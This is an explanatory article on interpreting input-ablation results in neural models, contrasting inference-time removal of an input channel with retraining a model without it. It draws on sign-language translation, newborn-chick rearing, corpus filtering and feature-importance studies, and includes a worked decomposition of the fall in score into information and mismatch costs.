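# Controlled rearing as a check on input ablation in neural models

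## Two explanations for a fall in score when input is removed

Input ablation is used to test which parts of its input a trained neural network depends on. A researcher removes one part, runs the network again, and takes the fall in its score as a measure of what that part contributed. Controlled rearing means training a network on deliberately restricted or altered input to learn what that input contributes. To check an ablation, the researcher trains a second network without the part in question and tests it without that part too.

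American Sign Language (ASL) uses the face and body as well as the hands. In *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that translates videos of ASL signing into English. In one test, they paired each of 119 videos with a correct translation and a copy with the number changed, such as "The movie starts at 7" and "The movie starts at 8", and checked which sentence the network rated as more probable. With the full video, it rated the correct sentence as more probable in 87% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When they greyed out the signer's face and repeated the test, accuracy fell to 77%, or about twelve fewer pairs.

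The natural reading is that the face carried information the translator needed. This is plausible even though ASL numbers are signed mainly with the hands, because signers sometimes mouth a word as they sign it, and Karabüklü and colleagues suggest that the mouth helps to show which sign is meant.

But the grey patch could also lower the score by disturbing the translation of signs that the hands make perfectly clear. The patch is still input. The software converts it into a list of numbers and passes them through the same calculations as before, which it learned from videos in which signers had faces.

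Both explanations predict a fall, so the fall is not evidence for one over the other. The ten points could come from lost information, disturbance, or a mixture of the two. Testing more videos would only measure the drop more precisely. A translator that had never received faces would help separate the two explanations. If it scored 87% on faceless video, the face was dispensable and the original drop came from disturbance. If it scored 77%, disturbance probably added little to the drop. Karabüklü and colleagues trained such a translator and concluded that unfamiliar input does not account for their ablation results.

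A neural network (a "model", in what follows) is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training consists of repeatedly running the model on an example, computing how bad its output was (the loss), and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss. For a model that predicts text, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next piece of text. A model that gave the correct piece a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, one that gave it one tenth has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it a probability of one has a loss of zero. In the number test, the translator gets a pair right when its average loss is lower on the correct sentence than on the altered one.

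The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples come, along with how often each kind occurs. Training lowers the loss on those inputs but does not directly control how the model responds to other kinds, so those responses may or may not be sensible. Researchers call a difference between training and test inputs a train-test mismatch, or distribution shift.

An input channel is a separable part of a model's input. The ASL translator has four: image crops of the face, the left hand and the right hand, and coordinates for the body's pose. In a model that reads text, the distant words could be one channel and the nearby words another. Inference-time ablation removes a channel from the input of a model that trained with it, without changing the weights ("inference" means running a model after training). Greying out the face did this to the translator, and it also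 created a train-test mismatch.

### Three questions about a channel

Ablation results are easy to over-read, partly because the phrase "the face matters" can mean at least three things.

A fall in score when the face is removed can mean that this model relies on the face. Reliance is how much one trained model's output depends on an input channel. A second model of the same design, trained from a different random starting point, might depend on the face more or less. Inference-time ablation gives more direct evidence about reliance than about anything else, because it leaves the model being studied unchanged.

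A fall in score can also mean that the face holds information a model of this kind could use. Usable information is the improvement in prediction that a given class of models can get from an input after training on it. Ablation can be a poor measure of it for two reasons. First, a model may fail to use an informative channel. ASL can mark an "if" clause with raised eyebrows and no hand sign, but on 50 videos of that sort the translator told "if" from "when" 68% of the time, whether or not its input included the eyes and eyebrows. Fifty videos is a small sample, and the result concerns only how this translator uses eyebrows, which do carry information about conditionals in ASL. Second, a model may rely heavily on a channel whose content is also available elsewhere. If the mouth and the hands both indicate "seven", a translator that learned the mouth shapes will do worse when the mouth is removed,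 while one trained without mouths could read the hands and lose nothing. The redundancy of a removed channel is the overlap between its information and that in the remaining channels.

Finally, the phrase can mean that a learner needs the face to learn the task. This is close to usable information, but neither implies the other. A channel may improve predictions a little without being necessary for decent performance. It may also be necessary during training and nearly useless afterwards. For example, a translator might learn to separate two similar handshapes because the mouth showed which was which during training. Once it can tell the handshapes apart, it no longer needs the mouth. Ablating the mouth at that point would show no reliance on it, even though a translator trained without mouths from the start might never have learned the distinction.

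### From chicks to language models

Biologists used controlled rearing to study what a learner needs before anyone applied the method to neural networks. They restrict what a newborn animal experiences and then test what it can do. Chicks are convenient subjects because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care, so an experimenter can control their surroundings from the start (*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, 2021).

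*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2013 experiment of this kind by Justin Wood. Thirty-five chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the screens showed that object, from the old range of viewpoints and from eleven new ones, opposite an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks were correct on 79% of trials with the familiar view and 69% with the new ones, where chance was 50%. So a chick can recognise an object from a new angle without having seen many objects, or even many sides of that one.

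The same research group extended the method to neural networks. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded images from the camera of a simulated agent moving through it at random. They collected 10,000 images for each of the four conditions in which the real chicks had lived. They trained image-processing networks on these images without labels, froze the weights, and added a simple classifier to identify which of two objects was in view. With the better training methods, the networks recognised objects from new viewpoints about as well as the chicks did, even when the classifier had learned from only one range of viewpoints per object. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects and the chicks were not. Lee and colleagues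 used the term "controlled rearing" for the networks as well as the chicks. Pandey and colleagues later extended the comparison to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

It is slightly unclear who first used the term "controlled rearing" for language models. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, define it as manipulating the data while holding the model constant, and credit Frank (2023), in *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*. Michael Frank is an author of both papers, so the credit is probably right. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, also use the phrase, in quotation marks and without a source. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance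 of Overgeneralization*, credit Frank together with Misra and Mahowald, but they cite a different 2023 article by Frank, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, which does not contain the phrase.

Feng and colleagues trace the practice, which is older than its name, to a 1999 paper by Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater on a neural network model of recursion in language. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, treat "filtered corpus training" as another name for the same line of research.

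Controlled rearing can also change the order of the input without removing any of it. Feng and colleagues trained models on about 29 million words of conversation with children, presented in order of the child's age, in reverse order, or shuffled. The models scored 75.6%, 77.6% and 76.9% respectively on a grammar test, so training in age order gave them no advantage.

### Filtering a corpus and removing a channel

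Most controlled rearing of language models changes the training text and keeps the test the same. Misra and Mahowald, for example, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are rare and also strange, because the article "a" goes with a plural noun. They found 2,448 of them in a training corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its utterances. They tested whether a model rated such a phrase, in sentences absent from training, above each of four damaged versions, such as one with the adjective and number swapped or one with the article missing. An answer counted as correct only if the model rated the original above all four, so chance was one in sixteen, or 6.25%.

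Models trained on the whole corpus scored about 70%. Misra and Mahowald then deleted the 2,448 cases, repeated other text to keep the total amount of training the same, and trained new models from scratch. These scored 47%. Direct examples evidently help, but models can score well above chance without them.

The search may have missed some examples. To check whether this mattered, Misra and Mahowald added 300 instances of a scrambled variant to the corpus, more than they thought they could have overlooked, and the results barely changed. To find where the remaining ability came from, they also deleted related and much more common patterns, such as "a few days" or sentences that treat a plural measure as singular ("five miles is a long way to go"). The models then assigned lower probability to the unseen phrases. Deleting a large random portion of the corpus had a smaller effect, so the loss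 of text alone is not a good explanation.

Wang and colleagues extended this work to children's grammatical errors in September 2026. English-speaking children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby", and later stop, though adults seldom correct them. According to one theory, hearing "made the baby laugh" gradually rules out the wrong form. Wang and colleagues trained models on conversations between children and caregivers, deleting either the "made … laugh" uses of a verb or an equal number of its other uses. The theory predicts that deleting the "made … laugh" sentences makes the wrong form more probable, but the opposite generally happened when they deleted the construction for individual verbs. When they deleted it for all verbs at once, the predicted effect appeared, but weakly. They suggest that the models treat the two constructions as similar, so exposure to one makes the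 other more acceptable.

In both studies the gap between training and test is deliberate. Misra and Mahowald wanted to know how a model handles a kind of phrase that was missing from its training, so they had to include that kind of phrase in the test.

Channel removal goes by the same word but has nearly the opposite purpose. The researcher takes the face out of every training and test video, so the model only ever processes faceless signers. Because the training and test videos match, any remaining disadvantage against a model trained and tested with faces cannot come from the novelty of the grey patch. Karabüklü and colleagues cite Misra and Mahowald as a precedent for their retraining, but rightly call the inspiration "loose". If they had followed the corpus-filtering recipe exactly, they would have trained a translator without faces and then tested it on ordinary video. Real faces would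 have been the unfamiliar input, and a low score would again have had two explanations.

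## Removing a channel from a trained model

In an inference-time ablation, the researcher chooses a channel and a replacement for it, runs the unchanged model on the altered test items, and compares the new score with the original. Karabüklü and colleagues, for example, replaced the face with grey.

The choice of channel limits what the researcher can learn. A face crop contains the mouth, the eyebrows and the direction of gaze, so greying out the whole crop cannot show which of them mattered. The choice of replacement causes more trouble. A network built to receive a face crop will not run without one, so the researcher has to supply substitute values, using a rule called the removal operator.

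### What goes in the gap

The simplest operator replaces the input with a constant, such as zeros, black or grey. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, attribute the popularity of black to a belief that inputs near zero are neutral. They object that black is an arbitrary choice if it covers only part of the input, or if the network adds constants of its own, as most networks do. A flat grey square in place of a face is also unlike anything in ordinary video.

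Another option is to replace the channel with its average over the dataset. Each value is then ordinary, but the combination may be unlike any real input. For example, the average of many signers' faces is a blur that doesn't look like any of them.

Shuffling keeps the channel's real values but reassigns them at random among the test items, so each video gets the face from another video. A signer's hands may then sign "seven" while the mouth forms "eight". This gives the translator false information instead of none, so a model that relies on the face may do worse than it would with no information from the face.

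In sampling, the researcher takes the replacement from a wider source, such as the training set or a random number generator. Choosing it without regard to the rest of the item produces the same odd pairings as shuffling, and random noise also lacks the structure of a real input. Choosing a replacement that fits the remaining channels avoids this, but the researcher needs a second model to determine which replacements fit.

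These choices change the result even when the model handles every input sensibly. Take a model that multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, with coefficients chosen to minimise the squared error on its training data. One input, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has coefficient β. On the training data:

- Replacing x with its average, 0.5, raises the mean squared error by β²/12, which is β² times the variance of x.
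- Shuffling x raises it by β²/6 on average, because the original value and its replacement both vary.
- Replacing x with zero raises it by β²/3, because the predictions also shift by β/2 on average.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves the result for shuffling, and the other two cases follow from the same algebra. For one model and one input, the largest figure is four times the smallest.

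### Blacked-out images and missingness bias

With a more complicated model, the replacement can itself do damage. Jain and colleagues measured this on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, by removing squares of 16 by 16 pixels a few at a time. They blacked out the squares for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture and so needs a complete rectangle of pixels. Their other model, ViT-S, is a vision transformer of similar size that cuts the picture into squares and processes them as a set, so they could delete squares without replacing them.

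As more squares were blacked out, the ResNet increasingly chose a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph with black squares scattered over a grid looks a little like a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, where the replacement causes the model to make errors instead of using what remains of the image. In one example, the ResNet labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. The transformer labelled it as a flatworm or a sea slug.

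Lost information is a poor explanation for the ResNet's changed answers. By the time only a quarter of the picture was black, its answers were mostly unrelated to its original ones. They also changed quickly when the squares that seemed least relevant were blacked out first. The measure of relevance was rough, but those squares should have contained little useful information.

The two models differed in both design and removal operator, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with squares blacked out. It still did much better than the ResNet, though not as well as when they deleted the squares. The harm done by a black square therefore depends on the model, and researchers cannot assume that an operator safe for one model is safe for another.

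Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel produced results close to those for black. Blurring the squares reduced the bias, but a blurred square still contains some of the original picture. Jain and colleagues could roughly identify the subject of images they had blurred all over. A smaller drop under blur may therefore mean that the input was less strange or that the removal was incomplete.

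The colour did matter for conclusions about individual images. LIME ranks the regions of an image by importance. It switches random sets of regions off, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours for the switched-off regions. For the ResNet, the lists of most important regions agreed across colours barely more than random lists would have. They also removed the top-ranked regions to see how fast the answers changed, and random rankings did about as well as LIME's because the bias was large enough to hide the differences between regions.

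If unfamiliarity causes the instability, training on images with missing squares should reduce it. Jain and colleagues trained another ResNet on images with half of the squares blacked out at random, and its answers were much more stable when they removed squares at test time. The same kind of training made little difference to the transformer, which suggests that deleting squares had caused little mismatch with its original training.

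### Shuffled columns and extrapolation

Shuffling is most common with tables of data, where each column is a feature such as age or income. Leo Breiman introduced this use in 2001 for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. A feature's importance is the model's average loss with that column shuffled, minus its average loss on the original data.

Shuffling a column causes problems when columns depend on each other. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. No training example resembles these cases, so the model has to extrapolate, and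 the importance score partly reflects how it extrapolates.

Hooker and Mentch tested this with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

Every feature ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so the coefficients give the correct order of importance. The first five features should tie, for example, and x₉ should rank above them. With 2,000 examples and independent features, shuffling gave the correct order for a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model. Hooker and Mentch then generated x₁ and x₂ with a correlation of 0.9 and changed nothing else. The forest and the neural network now ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉. The linear model still gave the correct order.

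The linear model avoided this problem because it applies the same coefficient everywhere and the true relationship was also linear, so its predictions remained accurate for combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occurred in training. The other two models are more flexible, and the data did not constrain them in those regions. A decision tree divides the space of inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in each box. If x₁ and x₂ nearly always rise and fall together, the tree's prediction for high x₁ and low x₂ has to come from examples with other combinations of values. When Hooker and Mentch made y depend on x₁ alone, a random forest's predictions still changed with x₂ in the empty corners, where one variable is high and the other low, so x₂ appeared to matter. When they trained a hundred neural networks on the same kind of data, the predictions varied much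 more between networks in the corners than where the data lay.

Extrapolation may not account for all of the inflated importance. Hooker and Mentch note that two correlated features that both matter produce a stronger joint signal, which leads the trees to split on them more often. That is a real change in how the forest works. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

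*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), the journal version that Hooker and Mentch wrote with Zhou, makes the same case against shuffling and recommends measures that involve further modelling, hence its subtitle, "variable importance requires at least one more model". The problem arises only when the model is flexible and its channels depend on each other. Neural networks that read sign language or match text to pictures usually meet both conditions.

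### Two ablations from 2026

Researchers still ablate channels at inference time without retraining the model, and how much they learn from this depends on the task. In *Beyond Local Surprise*, Liu, Jasti and colleagues (2026) built a model that reads a conversation in which one person can see a photograph, then tries to pick out that photograph from a large set. It ranked the right photograph first in 11.2% of conversations (its "recall at 1"), compared with 0.11% by chance. They then replaced the model's internal representation of either the text or the images with zeros, random numbers or an average. Recall at 1 fell to between 0.0% and 0.3% in all six cases, and they concluded that both channels are necessary.

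The conclusion is right, but the task guarantees it. The model compares a conversation with each photograph. If every photograph has the same representation, nothing distinguishes the candidates, and if every conversation does, the model has to rank the photographs in the same order every time. With average text, the right photograph was among the top ten in 1.1% of cases, which is exactly what chance predicts, and a model trained without any text could hardly have done better.

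The test is still a useful check for mistakes. Liu and colleagues intended it to rule out shortcuts through a single channel. If the order of the photographs had revealed the answer, for example, recall might have stayed high without the text. But because removing either text or images reduces the score to floor level, the test cannot show which one the model relies on more or how well it handles unfamiliar input.

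*Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) is more revealing because it tests two ways of removing the same channel from a malware detector. The detector classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless using four channels, all derived from the program file: a picture made from the bytes, a sound wave made from the bytes, the assembly code, and a list of the functions the program calls. A separate network, called an encoder, converts each channel into a list of numbers, and a final network combines the lists. The full detector correctly classified 98.3% of 20,154 test files, half of them malicious.

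When Howard and colleagues set the output of the picture encoder to zero, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. But the detector's predictions became heavily skewed when they left the encoder running and gave it a picture of all zeros or all ones. They suggest that padding is the cause. All the pictures are the same size, and zeros fill the remaining space when a program is short, so a picture of all zeros may resemble an extremely short program. Padding is probably only part of the explanation, because it does not account for the skew from ones.

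They also suggest why zeroing the output did less harm. They trained the network with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside it to zero, so the final network was already partly adapted to zeros. Dropout is only loosely similar, since it does not normally zero one entire channel and leave the others intact. Still, the small drop is good evidence that this detector relies little on the picture when it has the other three channels, while the skew is evidence only that it responds badly to a very odd picture.

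Howard and colleagues ablated the assembly code and the function list by replacing each with empty text. The detector also receives empty text, in both training and testing, when the software that extracts these channels fails. In their dataset, extraction of the assembly code failed for about 24% of malicious programs and 5% of harmless ones, so a missing channel is not neutral but is itself a clue that a program is malicious.

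Their detector's accuracy fell by 19.4 points to 78.9% when both the picture and the function list were removed, and its F1 score, which takes account of both false alarms and missed malware, was 0.8255. Because half of the test files were malicious, these two figures imply that the detector labelled about 42% of the harmless programs malicious and missed almost no malware. This is a drift towards one answer, like the ResNet's crosswords. A stricter threshold for calling a program malicious might recover some of the accuracy, so the fall probably exaggerates the damage to the detector's ability to tell malicious programs from harmless ones.

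### Why no fall is easier to interpret than a fall

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, give evidence that train-test mismatch often contributes to the fall in score. They trained classifiers on text and images together, then removed the images at test time, in 27 combinations of model design and dataset. The F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by an average of 4.74 points, ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. In 26 of the 27 combinations, a model trained on text alone scored higher than the model that had lost its images, but lower than the model with both channels.

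The text-only model and the ablated model had the same text, so missing information cannot explain the gap between them. The 27 combinations share datasets and components, so they are not 27 independent tests, but such a regular pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

A steady score is usually easier to explain than a drop. If the model's answers depended on the channel, replacing its contents should have disturbed them, and the strangeness of the replacement would normally have made things worse. A steady score is therefore evidence that the model does not rely on the channel for those test items, though it might for others. For example, a sign-language model that can translate sentences about numbers without the eyebrows may still need them for questions.

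A score can stay steady for several reasons even though the model uses the removed channel. A model already at chance has no room to fall. The test items may also be so easy that the model becomes much less certain but still gets them right, which would show up in the loss but not the accuracy. Removing the channel can also skew the model's answers towards the one that happens to be correct. If Howard and colleagues had tested only on malware, their detector would have seemed almost unaffected by losing the picture and the function list, because nearly all of its errors were on harmless programs.

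The test may also be too small to detect a real fall in accuracy. Suppose a researcher removes a channel and tests the model on 50 videos, and five answers change from right to wrong while none change the other way. Accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way one time in sixteen, which is above the usual cutoff of one in twenty for statistical significance.

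Finally, one channel may back up another. Removing the picture lowered the score of Howard and colleagues' detector by 0.4 points and removing the function list lowered it by 3.3, but removing both lowered it by 19.4. Someone who had removed only the picture might have concluded that the detector did not use it. Removing channels in pairs can expose this kind of redundancy, but it also takes the input further from anything in training. A detector that Howard and colleagues trained on assembly code alone scored 93.7% on files for which all four channels were available. The ablated detector had both the assembly code and the sound wave but scored only 78.9%, so its score is a poor guide to how useful those two channels are.

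An advantage of inference-time ablation over retraining is that it tests the detector already in use, while a new detector trained without pictures might work quite differently. Ablation also requires no access to the training data.

Removing a channel from a trained model also takes little computing time. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train a ResNet-50. By their timings, running it once over 10,000 test images takes about three seconds on a single processor. A researcher can therefore try several removal operators and check which answers change as well as how many. If the results differ between operators, at least some of the effect comes from the replacement. Similar results don't rule out mismatch, since black, average and random colours all skewed the ResNet in much the same way.

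## Retraining without the channel and what the comparison measures

In controlled rearing, the researcher removes the channel from every training example, trains a new model on what remains, and tests both the new and original models on the same items without the channel.

Researchers have to remove the channel from every stage of training. They train the sign language translator's video encoder first, then attach a text model and train the combination further. Karabüklü and colleagues masked the channel before retraining the encoder, then repeated the later stage as they had for the original. If they had masked the channel only in the later stage, the encoder would already have learned from faces.

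For the same reason, the new model has to start from fresh random weights. A translator that had learned to tell two handshapes apart by using the mouth would probably still tell them apart after a little more training with the mouth removed from its input. The rest of the training setup stays the same, including the network's design, the training examples and the number of passes over them, so that none of these can explain a difference in the results.

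The choice of removal operator matters much less here than in an ablation. If the face is grey in every training video, the patch feeds the same numbers into the network each time, and training adjusts the weights to that constant input. In a related comparison, *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) fills the gap with zeros and notes that any other constant would do, as would training on the remaining input alone. Shuffled values also work, given enough data, because a model can learn to disregard noise. Hooker and Mentch retrained after deleting a column and after shuffling it, and both methods ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation. The choice does matter if the replacement itself contains information about the answer.

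### Three losses

The comparison uses three losses, all from the same test items:

- A is the loss of the original model, trained and tested with the channel.
- B is the loss of the original model when the researcher tests it without the channel.
- C is the loss of the new model, trained and tested without the channel.

An ablation measures B − A. Adding and subtracting C splits that difference in two:

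B − A = (C − A) + (B − C)

C − A is the information penalty, which is how much worse a model does when it is trained and tested without the channel. B − C is the mismatch penalty, which is how much worse still a model does when it is trained with the channel and tested without it.

The signs reverse for scores such as accuracy, where higher is better. Both costs were positive in 26 of the 27 text-and-image classifiers that Sui and colleagues tested.

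The equation holds for any three numbers, so it is not evidence of anything by itself. Its usefulness depends on whether each term measures what its name suggests, and both names need some qualification.

### What the information cost estimates

The exact definition of usable information comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with a set of permitted models, V, which might contain one network design with every possible setting of its weights. Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can achieve when it predicts an outcome Y from an input X. The loss is the logarithmic one that text models use. Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest average loss without any input. The usable information is the difference:

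Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this becomes mutual information, the standard measure in information theory. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show why mutual information can be unhelpful. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. But a realistic model would learn almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, even though no processing can increase mutual information.

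So the information cost is relative to a class of models. If it is zero for the eyebrows, translators with this design gain nothing from them, but a better design might make use of them.

A model usually has other channels as well, and the relevant question is what the removed channel adds to them. Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to cover this. With Z for the removed channel and W for the remaining ones, the conditional form is:

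Iᵥ(Z → Y | W) = Hᵥ(Y | W) − Hᵥ(Y | W, Z)

C estimates the first term on the right and A estimates the second.

Hewitt and colleagues used the conditional form to measure how much the internal layers of ELMo, an older language model, reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. They first trained small classifiers on each layer and on the word alone, and subtracted the word's score from each layer's. The difference was 0.20 bits for the first layer that takes account of context and 0.16 for the second (a bit is about 0.69 in the units of loss used here). When they instead gave the classifier the word alongside the layer, the figures became 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between layers had therefore come from information that the word could supply anyway. By the same logic, a researcher who wants to know what faces add to hands should compare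 a translator that has both with one that has only hands, rather than a face-only translator with a hands-only one.

Both terms in the definition are minimums, while training finds only one model in the class, and not necessarily the best. Call the gap between a trained model's loss and the minimum its shortfall. Then:

C − A = usable information + the new model's shortfall − the original model's shortfall

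C − A is therefore a good estimate if both models are close to the best in their class. It is also good if both fall short of the best by the same amount, since the shortfalls cancel, but researchers can rarely check this. For example, if a team has spent months tuning its training recipe on complete videos, the recipe may suit faceless videos less well, and the extra loss would then look like information from the face.

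The comparison can also underestimate usable information. Usable information cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every class to include models that ignore the input, but O'Connor and Andreas (2021) obtained a negative estimate in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* They trained language models on Wikipedia text and, for some of them, deleted everything from the distant context except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In one condition, the model with the reduced context predicted new text better than the model with the complete context, and the result held over several training runs. They suspect overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training text that do not recur elsewhere. The complete context would have contained more of these patterns. If so, the shortfall of the model with the complete context was larger than the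 information in the deleted words.

More data helps with part of this problem. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error from estimating usable information with a finite sample. The bound typically halves when the sample grows fourfold, and it is looser for more flexible classes of models. But the proof assumes that the researcher has found the model with the lowest loss on the sample, which training a deep network does not guarantee.

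### A worked example with two correlated inputs

In simple cases, all three losses can be calculated exactly. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two inputs, Y = X₁ + X₂. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The loss is the mean squared error. This loss fits the definition above because, as Xu and colleagues show, usable information is the reduction in squared error for linear models that predict a bell curve of a certain fixed width.

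With plenty of data, a linear model learns the sum exactly, so A = 0. There are then three ways to do without X₂:

- Setting X₂ to zero makes the model predict X₁ alone. It misses by X₂, so the loss is the variance of X₂, which is 1.
- Shuffling X₂ makes the model add a value from some other item. It misses by the difference between two unrelated values, each with a variance of 1, so the loss is 2.
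- Retraining on X₁ alone produces a model that uses X₁ to estimate X₂ as well. The best estimate of X₂ is 0.9X₁, so the new model predicts 1.9X₁. It misses by X₂ − 0.9X₁, which has a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

The fall under zeroing is therefore 1, with 0.19 due to lost information and 0.81 due to mismatch. Under shuffling, lost information still accounts for 0.19, but mismatch accounts for 1.81. The variance of Y is 3.8, so zeroing would suggest that 26% of it depends on X₂, while the retrained model fails to predict only 5% of it.

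*Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result for linear models. Replacing an input with its average increases the mean squared error by the squared coefficient times the input's variance. Retraining without the input increases the error by the squared coefficient times the part of that variance that the other inputs cannot predict. In the example, retraining would increase the error by 0.75 with a correlation of 0.5, and by about 0.02 with a correlation of 0.99. Ablation would increase it by 1 in every case, because it does not account for redundancy between inputs.

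### What the mismatch cost contains

The 0.81 mismatch comes entirely from the model's fixed coefficient for X₁, not from the unfamiliarity of the input. If an item really had an X₂ of zero, its outcome would be X₁, which is what the model predicts. But zero is the wrong value for most items, and the model cannot raise its coefficient for X₁ from 1 to 1.9 to compensate.

A more flexible model can add to the mismatch cost in another way. Suppose it learns the same sum but adds 3 whenever the two inputs differ by more than 2. If the inputs follow a bell curve, this happens in about one item in 130,000, so training would barely penalize it and A would still be practically zero. When the researcher sets X₂ to zero, the model adds 3 whenever X₁ is above 2 or below −2, about 4.6% of the time. The loss rises by 9 × 0.046, or about 0.41, and B becomes 1.41. The mismatch cost is now 1.22, of which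 0.41 comes from odd behaviour on unfamiliar input and 0.81 arises because the model cannot give more weight to the remaining channel.

Retraining removes both parts at once, because the new model is tested on the kind of inputs it was trained on and has learned the best weight for X₁. The three losses alone don't show how much of the 1.22 came from each part, so B − C is not a pure measure of the harm from distribution shift. "Mismatch cost" is still a fair name for the total, since both parts arise from a difference between training and test conditions.

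The model's individual answers can help to separate the two parts. When Jain and colleagues' ResNet labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, it was clearly malfunctioning, because nothing in the rest of the photograph suggested a crossword. The case is less clear for the classifiers that Sui and colleagues tested without images. They may have responded badly to the missing images, or they may have given the text the modest weight that suited a model with images.

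### Two identical channels

Redundancy produces its most extreme results when one channel is an exact copy of another. Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a room from two thermometers that always agree, and that the readings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on some convenient scale. A linear model can use any mixture of the two:

prediction = w × first reading + (1 − w) × second reading

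Every value of w gives a loss of 0, so the training loss doesn't favor any particular value. If the researcher sets the second reading to zero, the loss becomes (1 − w)². A model that uses only the second thermometer (w = 0) then has a loss of 1, as bad as always guessing the average. A model that uses both equally has a loss of 0.25, and one that uses only the first has a loss of 0. A model retrained on the first thermometer also has a loss of 0, regardless of which of these models it replaces.

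The model with w = 0 loses all its performance under ablation and none when retrained without the channel. Both results are correct. Someone who has installed the model needs to know that it will fail if the second thermometer breaks, while someone deciding how many thermometers to buy needs to know that one is enough. Ablation measures a model's reliance on the channel, which can vary between equally accurate models. Retraining measures how much performance is lost when the channel's information is unavailable from the start. That loss depends on the task and the class of models, so it is the same for all of them.

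Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, accept that zero is the correct information cost for a duplicated input, but worry that users will conclude that the input is unrelated to the outcome. Removing channels together guards against this mistake. In the earlier example, the information cost is 0.19 when the model is retrained without X₁ or X₂ alone, but 3.8 when it is retrained without both. The two inputs share most of their information about the outcome, and removing them one at a time does not reveal it.

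Shapley values divide the shared part between the inputs. They average the increase in prediction error from removing an input over every combination of the other inputs, which in this example assigns 1.9 to each. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that the calculation can require thousands of retrained models, and that it can give substantial credit to an input that plays no part in producing the outcome but copies one that does. They prefer to take the increase in error from retraining without the input and divide it by the part of the input's variance that cannot be predicted from the others. In the example this is 0.19 divided by 0.19, or 1, which is the squared coefficient of X₂. The corrected figure measures how steeply the outcome changes with the input, but no longer how much worse the predictions become without it. It is undefined for identical thermometers, because the increase in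 error and the unpredictable variance are both zero.

### Reading the pattern of results

With perfect training and unlimited test data, the losses would satisfy A ≤ C ≤ B. A could not exceed C, because a model with the channel can learn to ignore it. C could not exceed B either, at least when the removal operator is a constant, because the new model has the same design and receives the same altered input as the ablated one, so it could match B with the original model's weights.

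Real results depart from this order, and the departures are informative.

| Pattern of losses | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| B is near C, and both are well above A | The fall under ablation is mostly information cost | Whether poor training has raised C and hidden a mismatch cost |
| C is near A, and B is well above both | Models of this kind can do without the channel, although the original model's score depends on it | Whether the original model relied on the channel's content or reacted badly to the replacement |
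| C is clearly between A and B | The channel adds something, and ablation exaggerates how much | How much of the mismatch cost is odd behaviour |
| C is above B | The new model is not close to the best in its class, so C − A overstates the usable information | Why the new model fell short |
| All three are close | The original model relies little on the channel for these items, and the channel adds little to the others | Whether other test items would give the same result |

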